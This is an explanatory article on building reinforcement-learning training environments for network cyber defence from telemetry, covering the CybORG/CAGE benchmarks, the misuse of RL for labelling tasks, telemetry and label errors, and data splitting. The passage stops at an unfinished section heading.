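# Reinforcement-learning environments built from system telemetry for cyber defence

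## What these environments are and the terms they use

A reinforcement-learning environment for cyber defence is a program in which a software agent practises protecting a computer network. The agent receives signs of what is happening on the network, chooses a response and gets a score. Over many thousands of attempts, it adjusts its choices to score better. Engineers build these programs from telemetry, the data that computers and networks record about their own activity.

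The agent has to learn a decision that is routine in security work. For example, when a workstation raises an alert because one of its processes has contacted a machine for the first time, the defender must decide whether to watch the workstation, investigate it or isolate it from the network. Waiting gives any intruder time to reach other machines, but isolating the workstation when there is no intruder interrupts an employee's work unnecessarily. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe the general situation, in which intrusions spread between hosts (individual computers) in minutes, most alerts are noise, and every response has drawbacks whether or not the host was compromised.

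Many organisations already automate the choice of response with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. Reinforcement learning would replace the playbook with a learned rule. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response rule came from reinforcement learning, so nearly all the evidence for this approach comes from the training environments.

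### States, rewards and what the agent cannot see

The agent is the defender, and the environment consists of the network, its ordinary users and the intruder. At each time step the environment supplies an observation, such as a few alert flags for each host, and the agent picks an action, such as isolating a workstation. The environment then computes what happens next and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training changes it to increase the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting condition to an end, often after a fixed number of steps.

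Rewards further off usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the quantity the agent tries to maximise from time *t* onward is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for its defenders, so damage 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight. With γ = 0.9, that damage would have almost no weight, and the agent would have almost no reason to prevent it.

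*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives sample rewards that can be applied to the workstation: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host from a clean copy, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps with γ = 0.99, the −2 applies at every step the intruder remains, and a restore works at once and keeps the intruder out. Restoring immediately then returns about −0.14, whether or not there is an intruder. Doing nothing for ten steps returns about −18.2 if the intruder is real and +0.96 if the alert was false. Restoring is therefore better by 18.0 if the intruder is real and worse by 1.1 if the alert was false, so the best policy restores whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above roughly 6%. This threshold follows from the rewards and isn't set directly. Raising the restore penalty from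 1 to 5 moves it to about 27%.

The standard mathematical model for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Hicks and colleagues write as the tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

Here *S* is the set of states the network can be in, *A* the set of actions, *R* the possible rewards and γ the discount factor. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that state *s′* follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

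An MDP rests on the Markov property, which means that the present state and the chosen action contain everything relevant to what happens next, so knowing the past as well would not improve the forecast. Security data easily violates this property. If an intruder stole an administrator's password an hour ago and then went quiet, a check of running processes finds nothing, just as it would on a network where no theft took place, yet the two networks have very different futures. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in security, gives stolen credentials as an example of attacker state that a defender cannot see. Of the 66 papers it reviewed, 17 modelled their task incorrectly and another 6 had minor errors of the same sort.

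The remedy is a model that admits the blind spot. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two items to the tuple:

$$\mathcal{P} = (S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

Ω is the set of possible observations. The observation function, *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*), is the probability that the agent receives observation *o* given the true state *s* and the action *a*. The simulator computes with the true state, but the agent never receives it. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026), the hidden state contains the network's layout, which hosts the intruder holds, how far the attack has progressed and what the defender has changed.

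The action *a* in the observation function matters for the workstation case because investigating a host reveals more than watching it. Doppalapudi and colleagues omit the action from theirs, which probably makes little difference because their defender can only place decoys, isolate hosts or do nothing.

A defender facing a POMDP needs some form of memory. It can keep a running estimate of the hidden state (a belief state) or use a neural network that carries information from step to step. Doppalapudi and colleagues instead put a fading record of past alerts into each observation, an approximation that takes less computation.

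Three kinds of telemetry feed those observations. A memory snapshot is a copy of a computer's working memory at one moment, and it can reveal running programs and malicious code that was never written to disk. A network trace is a record of the traffic between machines, either every packet or a summary of who contacted whom and how much data moved. Logs are time-stamped records that operating systems, applications and security tools write of events such as logins and program starts. Together these are far too much data to give a learning algorithm directly (Hicks and colleagues note that one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state), so engineers condense them into a short list of numbers.

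The network has three kinds of agent. Papers call the defender blue and the attacker red, after military exercises, and call the agents that stand in for ordinary users green. Usually only the defender learns, while the other two follow scripts. Green agents are easy to leave out, but Hicks and colleagues warn that without them a defender may learn to beat the attacker by severely restricting normal traffic, because the environment has no users to disrupt.

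### Practising away from the live network

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and an agent makes mostly errors early in training. An untrained defender will restore healthy servers and ignore infected ones until it learns from its rewards to do otherwise. On a working network, these mistakes would cause outages or breaches.

The other obstacle is the amount of practice a defender needs. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained each defender on a small company network for 2.5 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, or 25,000 staged intrusions. They repeated the training 25 times for every reward function they compared. At one decision a minute, a single run would occupy a live network for nearly five years, and no organisation can arrange for real intruders to attack on that schedule.

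The practice therefore takes place in a substitute. The two main kinds are simulations, which compute what would happen from a model, and emulations, which run real software on virtual machines or containers. The difference is clearest in CybORG, a training environment from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, because its developers defined every action for both. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) describes an action in the simulator as a set of preconditions and effects. For example, if the target has a weak password and a route to it exists, the attacker's session on that host switches from absent to present. In the emulator, the same action sends a real command, through professional security tools, to virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The simulator is fast but contains only what its developers thought to include, while the emulator is slower because it runs real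 software, whose quirks it also captures.

A replay of records plays back telemetry from a past incident. This is enough to train a detector that only has to label the data, but the replay doesn't change in response to a defender's actions. If the agent isolates the workstation at minute five, the recording still shows the intruder's traffic leaving it at minute six. Standen and colleagues rejected static data sets for a related reason, namely that the adversary's actions vary.

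Some systems combine emulation and simulation. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes CyGIL, an emulated network that automatically generates its own simulator. This is meant to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's performance in training and on a real network.

### From CyberBattleSim to language-model agents

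Public work on such environments picked up in 2021. That April, Microsoft released the code of CyberBattleSim, a deliberately abstract simulation of an intruder moving between machines after a first breach. It models each vulnerability as a condition, a probability of success and an outcome such as a leaked password, and runs no real exploits. The learning agent is the attacker, and the defender is a simple script that detects and reinstalls infected machines with preset probabilities. In Microsoft's toy example, a random attacker needed about 500 actions, a human newcomer about 50, and an optimal player about 20.

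CybORG followed in August 2021 and did allow users to train defenders. Both programs used OpenAI Gym, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning, which is why papers often call such environments "cyber gyms". According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024), the public release of CybORG contains only the simulator, so most outside researchers have never had access to the emulator.

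CybORG became the base for the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, organised by the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The dates below come from TTCP's notices, from its *Call for Submissions* (2021) to its *Call for Submissions* (2024).

| Challenge | Dates | Task |
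|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 | August 2021 to February 2022 | One defender, 13-host company network |
| CAGE 2 | April to July 2022 | The same kind of network, many more actions |
| CAGE 3 | September 2022 to February 2023 | Several defenders, a network of drones |
| CAGE 4 | February to May 2024 | Five cooperating defenders, a company network in separate zones, user agents |

Researchers also began to use large language models as defenders, at first in simulations with a single defender, such as CAGE 1. Castro, Campbell and colleagues tested them in CAGE 4 in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). Runs with five language-model defenders took about 104 times as long as runs with learned policies and scored worse than KEEP, one of the challenge's leading learned defenders. The models were small ones from early 2025, each setting had two episodes, and the prompts did not mention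 the reward.

By October 2026, the comparison could also favour a model with no training for the task. Doppalapudi and colleagues had such a model, with 70 billion parameters, defend simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. It held the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1% of steps at every size, while the reinforcement-learning defender needed retraining for each network. They tested only one scripted attacker, and they caution that the two kinds of defender were not matched on training data or computing power.

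The environments also moved from short numerical vectors toward the raw records a human analyst would read. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) has models investigate an attack by querying 57 tables of Microsoft security logs. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) adds tools for isolating hosts and blocking domains while the attack continues. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) does without the structured simulators of earlier work and reports recovery times 23% shorter than the frontier models it used as baselines. As a compromise, Martinez and colleagues kept the small, fast policy and used a language model only to give it small reward bonuses during training, then removed the language model before deployment.

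### The CAGE 2 network and MiniCAGE

Martinez and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, and CAGE 2 in particular has outlived its contest as a shared test bed. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organisers' own account, describe a small factory network of 13 hosts in three subnets:

- the user subnet, with five workstations;
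- the enterprise subnet, with three servers and the defender's own machine;
- the operational subnet, with three hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory running.

Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker has to take over machines in the first two before it can reach the third. Every episode begins with the attacker in full control of one workstation, User0. The defender can never evict the attacker from there, but it can affect how far the attacker spreads.

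The attacker spreads by repeating a fixed sequence of steps. It finds the hosts on a subnet, finds the services on a host, exploits one of them and escalates to full ("root") control. Its final step, which the game calls Impact, is to disrupt the operational server. The defender can counter at different points in this sequence. Monitor sweeps the whole network, and Analyse examines one host closely. Decoys are fake services that waste the attacker's time. Remove ejects an attacker who has exploited a host but does not yet have root control. Once the attacker has root control, only Restore works.

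The action list has 145 entries. Eleven actions need a target (Analyse, Remove, Restore and one for each of the eight decoy types), which gives 143 entries across 13 hosts. The other two entries are Sleep and Monitor, which need no target. The observation has 52 bits, four for each host.

Two scripts attack the network. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without that knowledge and tries to gain root control of every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing and is used to test whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone. Kiely and colleagues found that defenders' strategies varied with the attacker they faced. The strongest class of entries exploited this by using a selector to identify the script and hand control to a policy trained against it. This works when there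 are only two possible attackers, but real intruders are not limited to a known set.

CybORG is slow, and its CAGE 2 version had bugs. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found decoys with the wrong identity, exploits that did not trigger the reward penalty, and intrusions that never showed up in the observation. They released a repaired version and also MiniCAGE, a lightweight rewrite that runs many copies of the network in parallel on a single processor. With 100 copies, it was about 950 times as fast as the original.

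To check the rewrite, they ran six pairings of scripted defenders and attackers through both programs, 500 episodes each, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. That is good evidence that the programs agree in the situations those scripts reach, but a trained agent may well reach others.

Comparing scores requires care because descriptions of MiniCAGE's action space differ. Emerson and colleagues write that MiniCAGE merges the decoys into a single action per host, which by the arithmetic above would leave 54 actions, but Bates and colleagues, who trained on MiniCAGE, report the full 145.

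## Deciding whether the task needs reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is designed for tasks in which the agent's actions change what it sees next. In CAGE 2, for example, a defender that waits too long loses the option of Remove and has to use Restore. Many security tasks lack this property, and a simpler method will usually work for them with less data.

*Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) suggests using bandit algorithms where actions do not influence future states. These algorithms learn the best single choice and ignore what follows it. The paper also advises against any machine learning when an expert can easily write out the steps, as in a playbook.

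### Labelling, investigating and responding

A detector that labels records fails the test. It reads the summary of a network connection, marks it as attack or benign, and moves on to whatever connection the network produced next. The mark has no influence on that connection. (If the system blocks traffic on the strength of the mark, the mark has become a response.)

Investigating an intrusion only partly calls for reinforcement learning. Querying a log doesn't change what the intruder does, but it determines which evidence the investigator sees and can use to choose the next query. If ten queries cover everything and each takes a second, it is easier to run all ten and give the results to an ordinary classifier. Planning the order matters when queries are slow or there are too many to run, especially if the intruder keeps working in the meantime.

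In incident response, actions clearly affect later decisions, because isolating or restoring a host changes both the network and the intruder's options. The rewards in the MiniCAGE version that McFadden and colleagues used show why an agent needs to consider future steps. The agent loses 0.1 per step for each compromised workstation, 1 for each restore and 10 for each successful disruption of the operational server. An agent that counted only the immediate reward would never restore a workstation, because it would lose 1 to save 0.1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, a workstation that stays compromised for 100 steps brings a total penalty of about 6.3, even if the attacker never gets from there to the server.

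### Turning a dataset into an environment

Despite this, many papers on "reinforcement-learning intrusion detection" are about labelling. In *Deep Q-Learning based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021), for example, Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and Alavizadeh used NSL-KDD, a public collection of labelled network connections. The 41 measured features of a connection became the state, the possible labels (normal traffic and four types of attack) became the actions, and a correct label earned a reward. The program then fetched more records. They acknowledge that "there is no real action performed to the environment".

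*DRL-GAN* (2023) used the same 41 features in the same way. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) ran 2,000 Windows programs in a sandbox and reduced the behaviour of each to 103 numbers. Their agent labels each program as ransomware or benign, going through them in a fixed order and starting again after the last. In *SA-DRL* (2026), an episode is one pass through the training programs in shuffled order.

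The trouble comes from the discount factor. Take two programs, A (benign) and B (ransomware), with B always following A, and use the rewards from Ferdous and colleagues: +1 for a correct label, −2 for missed ransomware and −0.5 for a false alarm. The return that the agent credits to its label for A is

$$G_A = r_A + \gamma r_B$$

Now compare two passes through the pair:

| Pass | Label for A | Label for B | Return for A, γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 |
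|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign (correct, +1) | Benign (missed, −2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | Ransomware (false alarm, −0.5) | Ransomware (correct, +1) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

With γ = 0.9, the wrong label for A has the higher return only because the agent happened to label B correctly afterwards. B would have come next whatever the agent did with A. Over enough passes this averages out, so a positive discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. But in finite training, the neural network is fitting A's features to a number that partly depends on the reward for B. Q-learning, the family of algorithms in both papers, uses its current estimate of the best reward for B instead of the actual reward, and that estimate is just as unrelated to A.

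The discount factors (γ) that researchers used fit this account. Alavizadeh and colleagues got 78.1% accuracy with γ = 0.001, 74.7% with 0.1 and 75.8% with 0.9. They report only one figure per setting, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the best value they found was almost zero. Ferdous and colleagues chose 0.1 because a classification has no delayed consequences, but that reasoning implies γ should be 0.

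### Supervised learning, bandits and the option to defer

Supervised learning is the natural method for a labelled dataset because it fits a model directly to the correct answers. A label gives the reward for every possible answer, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent that guesses "scan" when the answer was "denial of service" learns only that "scan" was wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich note that anyone can convert a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning one by turning the loss into a reward, but that the result is a harder problem and it is unclear why one would do this. Alavizadeh and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning agent with a supervised network that took longer to train but reached 83% accuracy, five percentage points higher.

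A contextual bandit suits tasks where the feedback covers only the chosen action. The agent sees a situation (the context), picks one action and receives one reward, and its choice does not affect the next situation. This amounts to an MDP with one-step episodes. A mail filter that learns of its mistakes only from the messages it delivers is close to this setting. The review by McFadden and colleagues recommends contextual bandits for detection tasks with independent samples.

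An ordinary classifier with a suitable threshold can treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, which is the usual reason given for using reinforcement learning in detection. Suppose the classifier gives a program probability *p* of being ransomware. With the rewards above, flagging it earns an average reward of 1.5*p* − 0.5 and passing it earns 1 − 3*p*, so flagging is better whenever *p* is above one third. If the probabilities are accurate, no sequential learning is necessary.

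Letting the system defer to a human analyst is a better argument for reinforcement learning because it adds a real decision, but the same arithmetic still applies. For example, if deferring is worth 0.25, the best rule is to pass programs that are less than 25% likely to be malicious, flag those above 50% and defer the rest.

In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for learning this decision. They trained a one-step agent on Android apps, with extra reward for malware (about a tenth of the apps) and for more recent samples. They then tested it on apps from later years, when both malware and legitimate software had changed. They measured performance by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, averaged over the test period. Without deferral, the agent beat the best conventional classifier by 5.2 points on average across four combinations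 of dataset and features, though it lost by 3.7 points on one of them. The conventional classifiers included the agent's own network trained by supervised learning.

When the agent could defer and the conventional classifiers were allowed as many deferrals, the agent outperformed them in 11 of 12 settings. Its results ranged from 2.3 points worse to 42.7 points better, and the largest gains came with a compact set of features on which the conventional classifiers did very badly.

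However, an agent that maximised the deferral reward perfectly would never defer. The agent loses ten times the reward it gave up when it defers an app it would have labelled correctly, and gains a tenth of the penalty it avoided when it defers one it would have labelled wrongly. Giving the opposite label would lose less in the first case and gain more in the second. The 45 to 655 deferrals a month therefore came from policies that had not reached the optimum. A fixed value for deferring, as in the example with 0.25, avoids this problem.

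The same researchers also tested whether linking records does any harm. They retrained their agent with the older scheme, in which an episode runs through one record after another until the agent misses a piece of malware. The one-step version scored higher in 74 of 100 settings, by 2.3 points on average. But the older scheme also had a different reward, so the gain may not come from unlinking the records, and the linked version scored higher in three of the four settings with neither retraining nor deferral.

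Deferral becomes a sequential decision when analysts are scarce, because each deferral takes up a place in the review queue and the analysts' answers determine what the detector learns from next. *DRMD* cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google's store and about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. A model of the review queue would pass the test, but the one-step agent leaves the queue out.

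*A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Yang, Acuto and colleagues, 2024) finds that some deep reinforcement learning models match or beat conventional deep learning on public datasets, and it calls for tests on real networks. A high score on a fixed dataset shows that a model labels well, though the public datasets contain errors. It doesn't show that learning by interaction helped, since the model had nothing to interact with.

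### How common the mistake is

The best estimate comes from McFadden and colleagues' review of deep reinforcement learning in security, which checked 66 papers for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8, counting partial ones. They searched three academic databases in 2025 and narrowed 1,603 papers to the 66, which were published from 2018 to 2025 and had appeared in leading venues or gathered more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers checked each paper independently and agreed on 81.5% of the judgements. They settled the rest by discussion and decided unclear cases in the paper's favour.

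Three of the pitfalls concern the choice and definition of the task:

| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect model of the task | 17 papers (25.8%) | 6 papers (9.1%) |
| Incomplete specification of the problem | 4 papers (6.1%) | 35 papers (53.0%) |
| No adequate reason for using the method | 8 papers (12.1%) | 21 papers (31.8%) |

A model of the task can be wrong because it links independent records, omits relevant history from the state, or uses rewards that don't match the security goal. Even a small error can matter. One agent trained to find cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in other people's browsers, could not tell several different attack strings apart. McFadden and colleagues gave each string its own representation, which lengthened the state from 47 numbers to 53, and the share of flaws found rose from 75% to 85%. The confidence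 intervals over 20 runs overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The specification figure is less reliable than the others, because the reviewers agreed on it less often (75.8% of papers, against 89.4% for modelling). Papers most often left the state unclear (22 papers), followed by the transitions (18). Readers of these papers can't rebuild the environment or check whether the actions affect anything. Most papers that only partly justified using reinforcement learning argued for it in theory but didn't compare it with an existing method.

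These figures cover all of security. Fifteen of the papers deal with intrusion detection, where converting a dataset is most tempting, and only seven with autonomous network defence. The review doesn't break the pitfalls down by field, so they could be more or less common in network-defence environments.

### Writing the problem down

A written problem statement forces the designer to answer these questions before the code hides them. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, recommend writing one before making any decision about simulation or learning. For a company with forty workstations and a payroll server, it might read as follows:

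| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assets | The payroll database first, then the workstations |
| Attacker | Starts on one workstation with a stolen password, wants to copy the database, may wait days between steps |
| Permitted responses | Investigate any host and isolate any workstation; isolate the server only with a person's approval |
| Availability | The server is reachable for 99.5% of working hours |
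| Measures of success | How often the attacker reaches the database; hours of work lost to isolation |
| Uncertainty | Staff add and replace machines every month; the share of false alerts is unknown |
| Smallest version | One workstation, one server, one scripted attacker, some false alerts; the defender can wait, investigate or isolate |

The measures of success should be facts about the network, separate from the training reward, so that they can show when the agent is being rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Naming the playbook that the learned policy has to beat also helps. If isolating every workstation that raises an alert already meets the targets, the project doesn't need a learned policy.

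Reinforcement learning is hard to debug on a full network, which is the reason for building the smallest version. Hicks and colleagues advise simplifying the scale, the number of actions and the behaviour of users and attackers, while keeping the structure of the decision. In the payroll example, the attacker must still be able to move from the workstation to the server. Otherwise waiting does no later harm and the task shrinks to labelling. The false alerts must stay too, because without them the best policy is to isolate on every alert. The action list can shrink to two choices, as in a formulation Hicks and colleagues cite where the defender either intervenes now or keeps watching. This is still a sequential problem because the attacker keeps moving while the defender waits.

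## Recording telemetry and turning it into observations

The payroll defender has to use memory snapshots, network traces and logs to judge whether an intruder is on its workstation. Each source has blind spots, and the environment must reproduce them, or the agent will learn to rely on evidence that it won't have on a real network.

### Memory snapshots

A memory-capture program writes a snapshot of memory to a file, usually one 4-kilobyte page at a time. An analysis tool such as Volatility then uses the file to work out which processes were running, which libraries they had loaded and which network connections were open. It can also find executable code in a process that doesn't correspond to any program file, a sign that malware may have injected itself there. London Metropolitan University's *Reinforcement Learning Malware Investigation Dataset* consists of 26 such snapshots, half of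 them from infected machines. A snapshot shows one moment, so it can easily miss a program that ran for two seconds an hour earlier.

Copying a running system's memory can take several minutes, and the operating system keeps changing that memory during the copy, so the resulting file combines pages from different times. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, took ten snapshots of a virtual Linux desktop with 4 GiB of memory while it ran ordinary office programs. Copying took about nine minutes on average and 17 in the slowest case. All ten snapshots had errors in the page tables, which record where each process keeps its memory, with between 3 and 569 errors per snapshot.

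This fault, known as page smearing, can make one process's memory appear to belong to another. In one of the ten snapshots, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail program seemed to contain memory from the program that manages the graphical desktop. An analyst could mistake that for injected code. Some of these errors look valid, so no check of the file can find them.

The test machine was small, and larger ones probably do worse. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025) cites earlier work that found smearing common on systems under heavy load or with more than 8 GB of memory. Freezing the system before copying gives the best snapshots, according to *As if Time Had Stopped* (2023). The software that runs a virtual machine can freeze it, but an employee's laptop usually has to keep running.

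If an environment's memory snapshots all came from paused virtual machines, the agent won't encounter false signs of injected code until it runs on the live network. If the simulated "investigate" action returns a memory finding immediately, the agent will learn to expect the finding in one step, although it takes about ten minutes in practice.

### Network traces

Storing every packet takes a lot of space, so many systems keep summaries of flows instead. A flow is a group of packets that share source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and a transport protocol within a certain time. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen describe in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* how CICFlowMeter, a widely used tool, summarises flows. It ends a flow when the connection closes or after a time limit (120 seconds in the dataset they studied), then calculates about 80 statistics, such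 as the duration, the number of packets and the average gap between them. An intrusion detection system can also scan the traffic for suspicious patterns and produce alerts.

Network traces are good at showing movement between machines, and they are hard for an intruder to erase because the sensor is a separate device. But encryption hides the content of the traffic. If an intruder uses a stolen password to log in to the payroll server over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, the trace contains the two addresses, the time and the amount of data, and an administrator's login would look much the same. The trace also omits what the intruder does inside a machine and any traffic that doesn't pass the sensor.

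### Logs

Logs record much of what happens inside the machine. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool for Windows, logs system activity as events, each with a number identifying its type. *SubstratumGraphEnv* (Adewunmi, Raff and Purushotham, 2026) builds an environment from six of these types: process creation (event 1), a change to a file's creation time (2), the end of a process (5), a new file (11) and changes to the Windows registry (12 and 13).

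Process creation is the most useful of these because the event names the parent, the process that started the new one. PowerShell, a Windows command tool, is routine when an administrator's console starts it but suspicious when Microsoft Word starts it just after an employee opens an email attachment. Windows and Linux don't record these parent-child links by default, as Adewunmi and colleagues point out, so an organisation that starts recording them after an incident won't have them for the incident itself.

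Unlike a snapshot, a log preserves the order of events over weeks. But it covers only the events someone chose to record, and an intruder with full control of a machine can switch off logging. When a host that normally sends hundreds of events an hour suddenly stops, that is evidence of a possible intrusion, so the observation should include the time since each host last reported.

### Clocks, delays and ordinary activity

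Combining the sources requires a common clock. Suppose an intruder starts a program on the workstation at 10:00:25, and the program logs in to the server five seconds later. If the workstation's clock is 40 seconds fast, its log gives 10:01:05 for the program and the server's log gives 10:00:30 for the login. In the merged record, the login comes before the program that made it, and a model fitted to such records will get cause and effect backwards. Synchronising the machines' clocks before recording prevents most of this. Engineers can estimate any remaining offset from events that appear in two sources, such as a connection recorded in both the network trace and the server's log.

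Every record also has two times: when the event happened and when the record reached the defender. If a log collector forwards its data every five minutes, the agent shouldn't receive an event from 10:01 until 10:05. An environment that releases records by event time would show the agent that event four minutes early. Storing both times avoids this by letting the environment release records by arrival time. Martinez and colleagues make delay part of the task definition, so their defender receives late, partial signs of a compromise's consequences and never the attacker's position.

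The records also need plenty of ordinary activity, including activity that resembles an attack. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained a defender on eight virtual hosts with real software and emulated users. In the intrusion the paper describes, ordinary activity could explain each rise in alerts. An administrator's scripted health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an attacker's reconnaissance. A backup job opens an SSH session that overlaps the attacker's session on the same server. A web server sends legitimate queries to the database while the attacker copies it.

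Background activity that is too regular makes detection look easier than it is. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, tested four recent detectors on public collections of host logs. They found that artificial background activity, which repeated at predictable intervals, greatly inflated the rate at which detectors correctly cleared benign behaviour, and that conspicuous attacks inflated the rate at which they caught malicious behaviour. A defender trained with these detectors' apparent error rates would face far more false alarms in real use than in training.

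### Labels, and what re-checks of public datasets found

An environment builder needs labels to measure how often a detector fires on compromised and clean hosts, so errors in the labels become errors in the simulator. Suppose a detector fires in 60% of compromised minutes and 5% of clean ones, but 40% of the minutes labelled "attack" contain no attack because the intruder's connections failed. The measured detection rate will be 38%, and the agent will learn to rely on the detector less than it should.

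Such errors are common in the public datasets. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains more than 2.8 million flows from a staged network. Its makers labelled flows by address and time, so all traffic between an attacker and a victim during an attack window counted as an attack. Engelen and colleagues re-examined the original packets and found that the published windows were imprecise and that many "attack" flows carried no data from the attacker. They also found a bug in CICFlowMeter, which ended a TCP flow when one side signalled that it was finished, instead of waiting for both, and counted the last few packets as a new flow. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The researchers rebuilt or relabelled over 20% of the original traffic records.

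*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) extended the check to seven popular datasets and more than 65 types of attack, and found questionable design in all seven. Several attacks targeted closed ports and so never took place. In the TON IoT dataset, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class were DNS requests, which are ordinary lookups of machine names. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and a packet counter called time-to-live were enough to separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy, because of how the makers had set up their test network. The team also looked at 38 papers that used these datasets and found evidence in only a few that anyone had examined the raw packets.

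Correcting a dataset's labels can raise or lower a detector's measured performance. Flood and colleagues tested CADE, a published method for spotting unfamiliar attacks, with and without the timestamp, which can reveal attacks that all happen within short periods. On the original labels, removing the timestamp cut CADE's F1 score for infiltration attacks from almost 1.00 to 0.05. On the corrected labels, the score stayed above 0.99. For password guessing over SSH, however, the corrected labels lowered the score to 0.50 with the timestamp and zero without it.

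Host logs also have labelling problems. The most common test data come from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and researchers have published competing sets of labels for them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) scored the same output from one detector against two of these sets, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.944 with one and below 0.001 with the other. The comparison doesn't show which labels are right. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) checked the labels it considered most comprehensive against DARPA's own reports and found whole attacks missing, including a phishing email with a malicious attachment.

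Even correct labels may be too coarse for training a defender. Many host-log datasets label whole processes, and *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that such a label doesn't show which of a process's actions were malicious or when they happened. A simulator needs the minute of compromise to calculate the defender's response time. In a staged exercise, the simplest solution is for the attack script to log each action, when it happened and whether it succeeded.

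### Splitting records by time and by attack

Models are usually tested on records kept out of training. Choosing those records at random works badly for telemetry because neighbouring records are very similar. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, explains that random shuffling puts nearly identical records of the same moment in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising moments from its training data.

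*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured the effect by comparing a random split with one that held out whole recordings. With all features, the random split raised the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 93.5%. With only behavioural features, however, it lowered the precision of attack alarms from 86.8% to 73.4%. When the model had calendar timestamps, it caught more than 99% of attacks under either split, because the date alone was enough to identify them.

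Splitting by time is better, but data can still leak at the boundary because many models read records in overlapping windows. If each window holds 20 flows and starts five flows after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 15 flows, and a split between them puts those 15 in both the training and test sets. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this by starting each window where the last one ended. Scaling features with averages that include the test period also leaks data. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends calculating such statistics from past data only, and adding a delay to running totals so that a record doesn't influence its own features.

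A separate split by attack tests whether the defender can handle attacks it hasn't seen. Flood and colleagues advise against training and testing on the same attack class from the same dataset, because the flows are often nearly identical. Removing the copies can leave few examples of some attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cleaned the corrected version of CICIDS2017 and had 1.7 million flows left, of which 104 were web attacks and 36 were infiltration. Its test sets contained 32 web attacks, so a single miss changes the detection rate for that class by about three percentage points.

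The same rules apply to an environment. An engineer might use telemetry from January to June to set the alert rates and user behaviour for training, use July to September for testing, and leave one type of attack out of training. If the training and testing data come from the same period, the agent's test score will partly measure how well it learned patterns specific to that period.

### Vectors, graphs and text

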